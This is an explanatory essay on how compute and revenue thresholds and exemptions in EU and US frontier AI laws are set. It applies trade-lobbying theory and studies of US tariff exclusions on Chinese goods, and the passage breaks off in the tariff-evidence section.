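# The political economy of exemptions and thresholds in frontier AI regulation

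## What exemptions and thresholds do in AI law

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence usually bind only some of the companies that build it. An exemption frees a class of firms, models or uses from some or all of the duties a rule would otherwise impose. A threshold is a number, such as an amount of computing power or revenue, above which a duty applies. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have enacted laws for developers of the most capable models, and all four laws contain both exemptions and thresholds. The political economy of these provisions concerns who asks for them, who gets them and how much they reduce safety.

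California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) can treat two similar companies very differently. Suppose that each trains a general-purpose model with twice the computing power at which the law begins to apply, but one had $600 million in revenue last year and the other had $400 million. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), both are "frontier developers". Only the $600 million company is a "large frontier developer", because that category requires more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue.

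The $600 million company must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company must review the framework every year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its own models internally, by default every three months.

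The $400 million company has far fewer duties. When it releases its model, it must publish a short report that includes the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. But the clause on civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, covers only large frontier developers, so the Attorney General cannot use it to penalize a smaller developer that ignores its duties. A company below the computing threshold is not a frontier developer and has none of these duties.

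### How to count training compute

The computing line is a count of arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, and the total that a developer uses in training is the usual measure of a model's training compute. Training consists of adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, while it processes a very large body of text cut into word fragments called tokens. For each token the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. That gives a rule of thumb:

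training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens of text has an estimated training compute of 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is just under the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's strictest duties for models begin. Another trillion tokens would bring it to 1.08 × 10^25, just over. The American laws set their threshold at 10^26, ten times higher. A model of the same size would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach it, so in practice a developer would also enlarge the model. A model with 600 billion parameters would reach it with 28 trillion tokens.

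For models that use only some of their parameters to process each token, the formula counts only those active parameters. It also leaves out training after the main run, but California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) done at that stage.

### Four devices

A threshold is the simplest way to narrow a rule, and the California example contains two. The computing threshold reduces the number of models and firms the rule covers (coverage loss). The revenue threshold reduces the duties of firms below it that the rule still covers (duty loss).

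An open-source exemption depends on how a developer releases a model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but "open-source" in law usually also requires a free licence and published information about the model. The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for the firms that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover the Act's top class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to this class.

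California has no such exemption. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending House bill, would subject open release to more scrutiny. It lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which would require a new risk assessment and a new public report.

Sectoral exclusions exempt an industry or field, usually on the ground that another law already covers it. The EU Act leaves AI in cars and aircraft largely to the safety laws for those products, and it does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. The nearest equivalent in California's Act is its treatment of the federal government. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk omits lawful federal government activity, and the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer may therefore have fewer obligations for a model it supplies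 to a federal agency than for the same model sold to the public.

A deferred start date keeps a duty in the law but delays when developers must comply. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties for large developers begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU also postponed requirements through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment delayed requirements by 16 months for high-risk uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, rolled back nothing already in force, and added two prohibitions. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) give administrative reasons for the delay: technical standards and national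 authorities were late, and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

The FRONTIER Act defers its most demanding duty in a less visible way. The duty is continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence. It starts one year after the government first licenses such a body with room to take on a client, so it never takes effect if no body qualifies.

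### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Threshold | Exempt, wholly or partly | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended | In force; high-risk duties deferred to December 2027 and August 2028 | 10^25 FLOP: presumption of systemic risk | Military, defence and national-security uses; models solely for scientific research; open-source models below the top class (some duties) | All general-purpose models: documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary. Systemic risk: also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
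| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations; "large" above $500m annual revenue | Smaller frontier developers (framework, risk summaries, civil penalties); conflicting federal contracts | All: basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: also framework and risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10^26 operations; "large" above $500m annual revenue | Academic research; smaller frontier developers (framework) | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also framework and fees for oversight |
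| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 | Frontier developers, in a law modelled on California's and New York's; "large" above $500m annual revenue | Smaller frontier developers (framework, audit) | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also framework and annual outside audit |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Pending in the House | 10^26 operations; "large" above $50m revenue and from $1bn AI spending over 36 months; "very large" above $5bn and from $10bn | Smaller frontier developers (framework, audit); no open-source or academic exemption | All: transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also framework, annual audit, registration. Very large: also licensed outside assessment |

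The three state laws are similar because the later ones borrowed from the earlier. New York's first version applied a training-cost test of more than $100 million in addition to the 10^26 threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version adopts California's definition of which models count. It also omits a third-party audit that earlier drafts included, MultiState reports. Illinois then became the first state to require such an audit, though only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For now, only California's law is in force.

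Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act classifies companies by their spending on AI as well as their revenue. Both of the imaginary California companies would be "large" under the Act if each had spent $1 billion on AI over the past three years. If the $600 million company had spent only $800 million, it would not be "large" under the Act, though it is under California's law. A laboratory that spends many billions on research but sells almost nothing would also fall outside the large tier, because a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests.

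Some provisions of the bill ignore size. Its civil penalties for breaches of the transparency and reporting duties reach every frontier developer, unlike California's, and so does the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. (The bill as introduced misprints its computing line as "10✖26", which taken literally is 260 operations. The sponsors' summary has the intended figure.)

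These differences would matter more if the bill passed, because it would also bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in the same areas. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. A company that counts as large under California's law but not under the federal bill would then lose its state framework duty and gain no federal one. Passage is not imminent. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, as of mid-September, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

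### Why legislators draw lines

There are legitimate reasons for exemptions and thresholds, apart from lobbying. In September 2024, California's governor asked three academics and policy experts for advice on governing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Any policy has to define whom it covers, and a count of FLOP or users is one way to do that. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to state the outcome they seek, fit the threshold to it, and include a mechanism for later changing the number or replacing the metric.

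The California legislature itself gave proportion as its reason, citing "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" in the opening findings of SB 53. In a later finding, it conceded that models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. Scott Franklin, a Florida congressman who backs the federal bill, similarly argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, that the bill should apply to a "handful of companies" and leave start-ups alone.

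Part of the argument is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, and 10 percent from one that earns $10 million. This is a good argument for a computing threshold but a weaker one for adding a revenue threshold. If a chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs about $110 million. Newer chips reduce the cost, but a company that can spend anywhere near that much is not a small start-up, even if its revenue is low. The federal bill's spending test partly addresses this problem.

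Regulators are also short of staff, and a rule that covers hundreds of developers gives them hundreds of documents to read. New York has given this work to a new office within its Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and charges large developers for the oversight. The federal bill would also recover the cost of its register from large developers.

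A numerical threshold is also easy to administer. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins if the law will apply, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two criteria because a developer plans the number of parameters and training tokens in advance. It does less well on the third because outsiders can calculate it only if the developer discloses those figures.

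The federal bill falls short of what Bommasani and colleagues recommend for keeping thresholds current. It lets a Commerce Department official raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation and requires a review every two years of whether to do so, but only Congress could lower them. One factor the official must consider is progress in algorithmic efficiency, which lets developers build an equally capable model with less compute. That is at least as good a reason to lower the computing threshold as to raise it.

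### The comparison with tariffs

Good reasons for having a threshold or exemption do not explain why the threshold is $500 million rather than $100 million, or why one industry is exempt and another is not. Trade economists have faced a similar puzzle for longer. A tariff taxes imports of a whole category of goods, and a tariff exclusion exempts a particular product from that tax. Typically, an importer applies for an exclusion, arguing that it cannot find the product elsewhere or that the tariff would seriously harm its business. Domestic producers of the same goods may object before officials decide.

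AI rules share the main features of that arrangement. A general burden falls on a category, some members obtain relief, and the firms that want relief know far more than officials do about what the burden would cost them. An AI developer knows how long a safety evaluation takes and whether it would delay a product, just as a steel importer knows whether another mill could supply it. Officials have to rely on what such firms tell them or pay to find out for themselves.

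The EU Act lets a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP argue to the European Commission that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

Most AI exemptions work differently from tariff exclusions, which limits the comparison. A tariff office grants or denies thousands of separate requests from named applicants, so economists can test statistically which firms win. A legislature writes an AI exemption once, for a whole class, without naming any applicant. Those harmed also differ, because a tariff exclusion hurts a domestic competitor with a direct financial reason to object, whereas safety rules mostly protect members of the public, few of whom will know that an exemption exists.

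## Theory: when a government grants an exemption

The economics of lobbying starts from an imbalance between a few firms with a lot of money at stake and a public that barely notices. *The Political Economy of Trade Policy* (Gawande and Krishna, 2003) traces the idea to Mancur Olson (1965) and George Stigler (1971). Suppose an exemption saves one AI developer $30 million and costs 300 million people 15 cents each. The public loses $45 million, 50% more than the developer gains. But the developer can afford lobbyists, and hardly anyone will write to a legislator over 15 cents.

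Firms have trouble organising too. If 100 companies would share the $30 million, each stands to gain $300,000 whether or not it helps pay for the campaign, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. This problem, called free riding, is smaller in industries that have few firms or have most of their firms in one region, so those industries should win more favours. Olson later argued that groups are also more likely to organise when economic change threatens their income. A new safety rule threatens AI developers in this way, and they can estimate its cost in advance, while most of the people it would protect don't know that they would be hurt without it.

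Gawande and Krishna also describe explanations for favours other than concentration, in which governments help industries with many voters, protect low-paid workers out of fairness, or avoid disturbing existing arrangements. Robert Baldwin's regressions on American tariffs in 1976 gave some support to all of these explanations, including concentration. Tariffs were higher in industries with fewer firms, but also in those with more employees and lower wages. The motive for exempting small AI developers is just as ambiguous, because the text of the law would be the same whether start-ups had lobbied well or legislators thought the burden unfair.

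### The price of a tariff

Concentration helps explain who asks for a favour, but not how large a favour the government will grant. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman gave trade economists a way to work that out in *Protection for Sale* (1994). In their model, the owners of some industries have formed lobbies. Each lobby tells the government how much money it would contribute for each possible set of tariffs. The government then chooses the tariffs that maximise:

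a × W + C

C is total contributions. W is the welfare of everyone in the country: wages, profits, tariff revenue, and what consumers gain by paying less for goods than they would have been willing to pay. The weight the government gives to a dollar of welfare relative to a dollar of contributions is a. It works like a price, as Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga explain in *What Governments Maximize and Why*. If a is 1, the government will accept $1 in contributions for every dollar that a tariff costs the country, and if a is 10, it will demand $10.

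A lobby has no reason to overpay, so it offers just enough to leave the government as well off as if the lobby had stayed away. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2008), in *Is Protection Really for Sale?*, show that the outcome is the same as if the government maximised national welfare with some extra weight on organised groups. A dollar of profit in an organised industry counts as 1 + a, and a dollar for anyone else counts as a. The tariff on each good follows from that:

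t / (1 + t) = [(I − α) / (a + α)] × (z / e)

- t is the tariff as a share of the world price, so 0.25 means 25 percent.
- I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not.
- α is the share of the population that belongs to a lobby.
- a is the government's weight on welfare, as before.
- z is domestic output of the good divided by imports.
- e is the elasticity of import demand: the percentage by which imports fall when the price rises by 1 percent.

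In an invented example, an industry has a lobby and domestic output four times as large as imports (z = 4), and lobby members are a negligible share of the country's population (α = 0). If e is 2 and a is 10, the right-hand side is 1/10 × 4/2, or 0.2, and the tariff is 25 percent. If a is 50, the tariff is about 4 percent. If the industry has no lobby, the tariff is zero.

The ratio z/e reflects what each side has at stake. A tariff raises the price of everything the domestic industry sells, so an industry with large output gains more. The country loses mainly through the imports it gives up, and that loss is small when imports are few or respond little to price. The government therefore gives the most protection where a dollar for the lobby costs everyone else the least. Goldberg and Maggi (1999) point out that if every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, the result is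 free trade, because the lobbies' interests then add up to those of the whole country.

A direct payment would usually help an industry at less cost to the country than a tariff. Grossman and Helpman explain that lobbies may still prefer the tariff because, if the government could simply hand out money, lobbies would compete harder for it and politicians would keep more of the gain. In AI law, the equivalent of a direct payment would be a public fund for start-ups' audits, which would spare them the expense while keeping the audits.

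### From a tariff to an exemption

The same reasoning works for an exemption, which a government either grants or refuses. Let B be the amount that the exemption saves a firm, and H the harm to members of the public, who have no lobby. The firm's savings are part of national welfare, so the exemption changes welfare by B − H. If H is larger than B, the government will want a × (H − B) in compensation. The firm will pay at most B. The two can strike a deal if B is at least a × (H − B), which rearranges to:

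(1 + a) × B ≥ a × H

The government will tolerate harm of up to B + B/a. It would grant an exemption with H below B even without lobbying, because the country gains from it, so lobbying only raises the limit from B to B + B/a.

Suppose B is $30 million. If a is 2, the government will tolerate harm of up to $45 million, so the exemption that costs each person 15 cents just qualifies. An exemption that did $40 million of harm would require $20 million in contributions. If a is 50, the limit falls to $30.6 million, and the government grants almost no exemption that a government that cared only about welfare would refuse.

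Now suppose the exemption would also cost an organised rival $10 million, perhaps because the rival must still pay for audits while its competitor does not. The rival will spend up to $10 million to stop the exemption, and its loss also counts in national welfare. This cancels $10 million of the firm's savings, so the government weighs the remaining $20 million against the harm to the public. With a at 2, the most public harm the government will accept falls from $45 million to $30 million. If the public also had an effective lobby, the government would grant only exemptions that saved firms more than they cost everyone else.

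AI exemptions usually cover a class of firms, many of which never lobby. Savings to the firms that don't lobby count only with weight a. If organised firms would save $5 million of the $30 million and unorganised firms the other $25 million, the limit is $32.5 million when a is 2. A class exemption is therefore harder to get than an exemption for one well-organised firm with the same total savings, unless legislators favour the class for some other reason.

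H is the hardest quantity to estimate. Economists can estimate the cost of a tariff from prices and quantities, but the harm from an AI exemption depends on the chance of a rare accident. Suppose that freeing a developer from outside audits raises the yearly probability of a $40 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected harm is $40 million a year, and a government with a = 50 would refuse to grant an exemption that saves the developer $30 million. If officials believe the increase is one in ten thousand, they will put the harm at $4 million and grant the exemption without any contribution. In this example, a tenfold disagreement about risk matters far more than whether the government cares a great deal or only moderately about welfare. Officials may also leave out some of the harm, since a state government answers to its own residents but a disaster could hurt people anywhere.

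### Why the estimates are a puzzle

If economists knew a, they could say how much more harm a government would accept because of lobbying. Their estimates for the United States are so high that, taken literally, they imply almost none. Goldberg and Maggi used 1983 data on American nontariff barriers, such as quotas and antidumping duties. The pattern of protection was broadly consistent with the model, but the estimated weight on welfare was about 0.98, compared with 0.02 for contributions. Imai and colleagues list the corresponding value of a as about 70, and they list 3,175 for Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's *Is Protection for Sale?* (2000). At the higher value, lobbying for a $30 million exemption would raise the limit on harm by less than $10,000.

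Later work produced lower figures. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga applied a simpler version of the formula, in which every industry has a lobby, to 54 countries and estimated a at 26 for the United States, about 11 for France, 12 for Germany and 0.06 for Nepal. Their ranking of countries roughly matches an index of perceived corruption, which is some reason to think a measures something real. But even the American figure would raise the limit for a $30 million exemption by only about $1.1 million.

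The high estimates are hard to reconcile with how little firms contribute. In the model, a payment compensates the government for the damage a policy does to welfare, so if a government adopts damaging policies in return for small payments, a must be low. Imai and colleagues explain that most researchers never compared the payments with the damage. Instead, they inferred a from the pattern of protection across industries and used contribution data mainly to decide which industries counted as organised. A study of foreign lobbying for lower American tariffs, by Hiau Looi Kee, Marcelo Olarreaga and Peri Silva, used the contributions directly. Its results suggest that the government values a dollar of contributions five times as much as a dollar of welfare. That makes a equal to 0.2, which would allow $180 million of harm for a $30 million saving. Depending on the method, then, contributions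 appear to sway the American government either hardly at all or very easily.

Other evidence also suggests that the model may be wrong. The two studies with the high estimates also imply that 88 and 98 percent of Americans belong to an industry lobby, which is hard to believe. Imai and colleagues describe a much simpler model without contributions, in which an industry can get a quota once imports pass a trigger level, but only organised industries manage to ask. They ran the standard regressions on data simulated from this model and obtained coefficients close to the published ones. So the published results may show only that organised industries make better use of the procedures open to them.

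This alternative fits parts of AI law well. Providers with large legal and technical staffs can make a better case to the European Commission that a model above the threshold presents no systemic risk, so they could win more often without giving officials anything. European evidence also suggests caution in treating money as the cause. Imai and colleagues report that Marianna Belloc found that EU tariff policy follows the pattern Grossman and Helpman predict, even though the law prohibits contributions to the officials who decide. Firms may be paying in secret, or the pattern may have some other cause.

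The weight on welfare, a, may also vary between policies in the same country. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga draw on a later model of elections by Grossman and Helpman, in which politicians spend contributions on advertising that sways uninformed voters. In that model, a is proportional to the ratio of informed to uninformed voters, which is 1 if half of voters are informed and 1/9 if one in ten is. The three economists use this to compare countries, but it may apply even better to individual provisions. Many voters have an opinion on whether the government should regulate AI, but very few know whether a statute counts the compute from fine-tuning. If the model does apply to provisions, lobbying can influence a statute's definitions more than its headline duties.

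None of these estimates gives a reliable value of *a* for AI policy. But at any value of *a*, an exemption is more likely when the savings are larger, the perceived harm is smaller and there is no organised opponent.

### Exclusions that let an agreement pass

Exemptions can also decide whether there is a rule at all, which the discussion so far has taken as given. Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *The Politics of Free-Trade Agreements*, asked when two governments can agree to abolish tariffs between their countries. Exporters in each country gain access to the other's market, while industries that compete with imports lose protection. The paper compares an agreement that must cover all trade between the two countries with one that may leave out a few politically sensitive sectors. A government that could not sign the first may be able to sign the second, because the exclusions remove the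 opposition that would hurt it most politically. *Exclusions for Sale* later tested which industries obtain exclusions, starting from the view that many successful agreements depended on them.

An AI bill can work the same way. Suppose a bill would cover large AI developers and medical device makers, again with invented numbers and a = 2. For each group, the political value of coverage is a times the harm the rule prevents, minus (1 + a) times the cost of compliance.

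| Group | Harm prevented | Cost of compliance | Political value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | $60m | $30m | 2 × 60 − 3 × 30 = +30 |
| Device makers | $42m | $40m | 2 × 42 − 3 × 40 = −36 |
| Both | $102m | $70m | −6 |

The bill fails if it has to cover both groups but passes if legislators can exempt the device makers. Exempting them means giving up a rule with a net benefit of $2 million to get one with a net benefit of $30 million.

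Whether an exemption weakens safety therefore depends on what would have happened without it. Supporters can say the alternative was no law, and sometimes they will be right. But they have an incentive to say so even when the bill would have passed without the exemption, and an outsider who sees only the final text cannot tell whether the claim is true.

Trade law limits such bargains. Article XXIV of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets countries form a free-trade area only if they remove barriers on "substantially all the trade" between them. The treaty gives no percentage, and governments have long disagreed about what the phrase requires, but it still restricts how much they can exclude. A government that leaves out dairy has less room to leave out sugar, so the two industries compete to be excluded. The limit can also prevent agreements that would need more exclusions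 than it allows.

AI legislation has no equivalent. A legislature that regulates frontier developers does not have to cover substantially all of them, or of the computing power they use. Exempting one group does not leave less room to exempt another, so the groups have no reason to oppose each other and may even campaign together. A bill can lose much of its coverage through a series of exemptions that each seemed a reasonable concession to get it passed.

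### What officials learn from lobbying

Grossman and Helpman treat lobbying as an exchange in which a firm offers money or political support and receives a favour. The information account explains much of the same behaviour without assuming a trade. Officials do not know what a rule would cost each firm, and lobbying gives firms a credible way to tell them.

Talk alone is not credible, because every firm would like officials to believe its costs are high. Suppose an audit rule would cost a developer either $30 million or $3 million, and only the developer knows which. If a serious lobbying campaign costs $5 million, only a developer facing the $30 million cost will pay for one. Economists call such spending a costly signal. Officials can infer the developer's cost from whether it pays for a campaign, even though they receive none of the money.

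Lobbying of this sort can improve policy by steering relief to the firms with the highest costs, but it has two weaknesses in the case of AI. First, the signal works best for large firms, because a start-up that a $2 million audit would bankrupt cannot spend $5 million to prove it. Second, the signal concerns only B, so regulators cannot infer from a developer's willingness to pay for lobbyists how much danger its exemption would create for other people.

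Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, think costly signals best explain lobbying for exclusions from the tariffs the United States imposed on Chinese goods from 2018. They doubt that lobbyists gave officials much new information, since each firm had already set out the facts in its application. Officials did not need help with the work either, because it consisted of approving or rejecting requests under an established procedure. They also doubt that trades of favours explain most of the lobbying, because most of the firms lobbied Congress, while the US Trade Representative, part of the executive branch, made the decisions.

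Their reasons for discounting information and practical help do not apply to AI legislation, where there is no application form and the task is not routine. Legislators need to know how long a safety evaluation takes, and their staff need a definition of training compute that developers can apply. Companies can provide both. A legislator might adopt a company's wording because it was the only workable text available, without receiving a favour in return.

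Researchers can test the two accounts against each other when officials decide many individual cases. If lobbying works through information, the party a firm supported at the last election should not affect its chance of an exemption. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that it did for the China tariffs, which suggests that lobbying works through exchange. A single vote on an AI bill does not allow this comparison. Even if a developer's donations, technical briefings and exemption are all on record, the record may not show whether the donations or the briefings led to the exemption.

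Both accounts also leave open whether a firm lobbies alone or through a trade association. In Song Kim found in 2017 that product differentiation leads firms to lobby individually and leads to lower tariffs, as Eldes and colleagues summarise. Free riding explains why. If ten importers buy identical steel, a tariff cut that one of them wins also helps the other nine. A firm whose product has no close equivalent keeps most of the benefit, so it has reason to pay for the campaign itself. Bombardini allows for this in a version of the Grossman–Helpman model where each firm, rather than the industry, decides whether to lobby.

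AI developers differ in what they build, how they train it and how they release it. An exemption for all open-weight models helps every developer that releases its weights, so some will leave the lobbying to others. A definition that omits the compute used in one training method may help only the company that relies on that method. Trade associations are therefore likely to lobby more on broad thresholds, and individual companies more on definitions.

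### Five predictions

These theories lead to five predictions about exemptions in AI law. Each could turn out to be wrong.

1. Exemptions go to firms or groups with large, concentrated savings. In AI law, the main beneficiaries would be a few companies that each save millions, even when the stated purpose is to help small business. California's revenue threshold is a good test. It helps only companies that train very large models and sell relatively little. There are few of these, and each saves the cost of a safety framework. The prediction would fail if most relief went to large numbers of small firms that never organised, while companies with more at stake lobbied for relief and did not get it. Fairness to small firms would then be the better explanation.

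2. Exemptions go to those whose aims match the government's. Eldes and colleagues argue that officials who want to protect jobs and growth will respond most to large employers, but not to those whose subsidiaries in China would share the benefit. In AI, the relevant aims include military strength and a lead over foreign competitors. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes governments that use AI rules to promote national interests and companies that sometimes try to capture those rules. One would expect exemptions for defence uses and for domestic developers that a government regards as strategically important. It is easy to make this prediction true by definition, by looking at who got an exemption and concluding that the government must have wanted to help them. A fair test would take the government's aims from budgets and speeches that came before the bill. Evidence against the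 prediction would be that firms with similar savings and similar lobbying succeed equally often whether or not they serve those aims.

3. Exemptions go to those without an opposing lobby. Exporters can be such a lobby in trade, and Gawande, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy*, give them a central place as a counterweight to protection. In AI law, duties that protect an organised industry should survive where duties that protect the general public do not. The EU's open-source exemption has this shape, since the duties it leaves in place, on copyright and training data, are useful to publishers and record companies. If exemptions passed just as often over determined, well-funded opposition, the prediction would be wrong. Simple counts could mislead, though, because opponents may campaign only against the exemptions that look likely to pass.

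4. Connections count most where officials have unsupervised discretion. Fotak and colleagues found that political contributions were related to decisions on the China tariffs, which had no effective oversight, but not to decisions on steel and aluminium tariffs, which an Inspector General oversaw. A fixed computing threshold leaves an official nothing to decide once the developer has counted its FLOP. The European Commission has much more latitude when it judges whether a model above the threshold really presents systemic risk, as would a Commerce Department official with the power to raise the federal bill's thresholds. Well-connected companies should do better in decisions of this kind, especially if officials do not publish their reasons. If they did no better there than under fixed rules with outside review, the prediction would fail. The bargaining that sets a fixed threshold is another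 matter, since legislators have wide discretion until they vote.

5. The prospect of exemptions changes how strict the general rule is. If legislators can exempt their most effective opponents, they may impose tougher duties on everyone else. The effect could also run the other way, because firms that remain subject to the rule can complain that their competitors escaped it and demand lighter duties for themselves. Trade economists have used calibrated models to estimate the effect for tariffs. For AI, the evidence would come from successive drafts of a bill: an outside audit might appear in the same amendment that exempts smaller developers, or disappear when legislators remove the exemption. Illinois requires audits only of large developers, which fits the prediction but does not establish it, since legislators might have required audits anyway. If the duties on covered firms stayed the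 same from draft to draft while the exemptions grew and shrank, the prediction would be wrong.

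## Statistical studies of who won tariff exclusions

The best statistical evidence on who wins exemptions comes from the tariffs the United States imposed on Chinese goods from 2018. Over the next two years, companies and trade associations filed about 52,700 requests to exclude particular products, and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) granted 12.9 percent of them. Because the USTR published the requests and its decisions, economists could compare successful and unsuccessful applicants.

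### How the process worked

The USTR imposed the tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. It announced the products in four lists. The first two covered about $50 billion of imports a year, largely machinery, chemicals and other goods that businesses buy. The next two covered about $320 billion and included many more consumer goods. The Act did not require the USTR to offer exclusions, but it did so after companies complained that they could buy some products only from China.

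According to GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021), a report by the audit agency of Congress, officials considered five questions:

- Is the product available only from China?
- Would the tariff cause severe economic harm to the applicant or to other US interests?
- Is the product strategically important to China, for example under its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan?
- Would an exclusion undermine the purpose of the tariffs?
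- Is the product description precise enough for customs officers to apply?

No single answer was decisive. Officials never defined "severe economic harm", though failure to show it was the most common reason for denial, cited in 69 percent of denials. They considered the company's size, how much it imported and whether it could absorb the tariff, but had no fixed cut-offs. For most of this they relied on what the applicant told them. GAO read 16 case files and found that reviewers had treated multiple requests from the same company inconsistently. One file contained no explanation of the final decision. Companies had no formal way to appeal (Yan 2025, *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*).

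Each exclusion covered a product regardless of who imported it, so a company could benefit without having applied. The USTR combined about 6,700 successful requests into some 2,200 exclusions. By the end of 2020, exclusions had saved importers about $14 billion. The exclusions were temporary, and the USTR let three-quarters of them expire.

### Donations

Fotak and colleagues studied only companies listed on the stock market, whose accounts are public. This left 7,015 requests, about 13 percent of the total, and officials approved 14.6 percent of them. The study recorded each company's lobbying spending and the donations made by its political action committee, a fund that collects money from employees and gives it to candidates. Both measures cover the 2016 election cycle, two years before the tariffs, so the companies were not donating to win a particular exclusion, and any benefit from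 donations would have been a reward for past support.

The economists divided each figure by the company's total assets. They used a probit regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, to compare companies that had similar finances and were in the same industry and on the same tariff list. The table gives the results in percentage points. A standard deviation measures how much companies differ from one another.

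| Difference between requests | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Republican donations higher by one standard deviation | +3.94 points |
| Democratic donations higher by one standard deviation | −3.40 points |
| Lobbying spending higher by one standard deviation | +2.15 points |
| Substitutes available outside China | −3.3 points |
| Product on a "Made in China 2025" list | −67.3 points |

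A company with the average 14.6 percent chance of winning an exclusion would therefore have had a chance of about 18.5 percent if it had given one standard deviation more to Republicans. Fotak and colleagues estimate that, without any political spending, the USTR would have approved about 930 of the requests in their sample instead of 1,024. The difference of 94 is a net figure, so it leaves out cases where one company lost an exclusion because of its donations and another gained one.

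The last number in the table cannot be taken literally, because a 14.6 percent chance cannot fall by 67 points. It is so large because the USTR almost never approved requests for products on the list, which made up 39 percent of the sample. If the USTR approved none of those requests, it approved about 24 percent of the rest, so the real gap is closer to 24 points. That would still make China's industrial plan the most important factor in the study.

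GAO's figures cast some doubt on this. Harm and availability together account for 92 percent of the reasons for denial, which leaves at most 8 percent for strategic importance. Requests for products in advanced-technology categories also succeeded more often than others, at 27 percent against 12 percent. Fotak and colleagues took their list of strategic products from a newspaper because applicants had often left the question about strategic importance blank or misunderstood it. The list may partly reflect some other feature of those products.

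The result for donations is firmer than the result for lobbying. It held when the economists left out Republican states, compared only companies in the same state, or controlled for a company's number of employees. The estimate for lobbying stayed positive in the same-state comparison but was no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain it.

The study's estimate of what an exclusion was worth looks too high. Share prices rose by about half a percent around an approval, which amounts to $51 million for the median company. Multiplying that by the number of approvals in the sample gives more than $50 billion, but all importers together had saved only about $14 billion in tariffs by the end of 2020. One possible reason is that the estimate counts the same rise in a company's share price several times. This would happen if a company won several exclusions at once, and the average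 company in the sample filed about 20 requests.

### Lobbying on the tariff itself

Eldes and colleagues read several thousand lobbying reports from 2018 to 2020 and picked out those that concerned the China tariffs. This is more precise than using a company's total lobbying budget, most of which may go to lobbying on taxes or patents. They also covered all 52,746 exclusion requests, including those from private companies.

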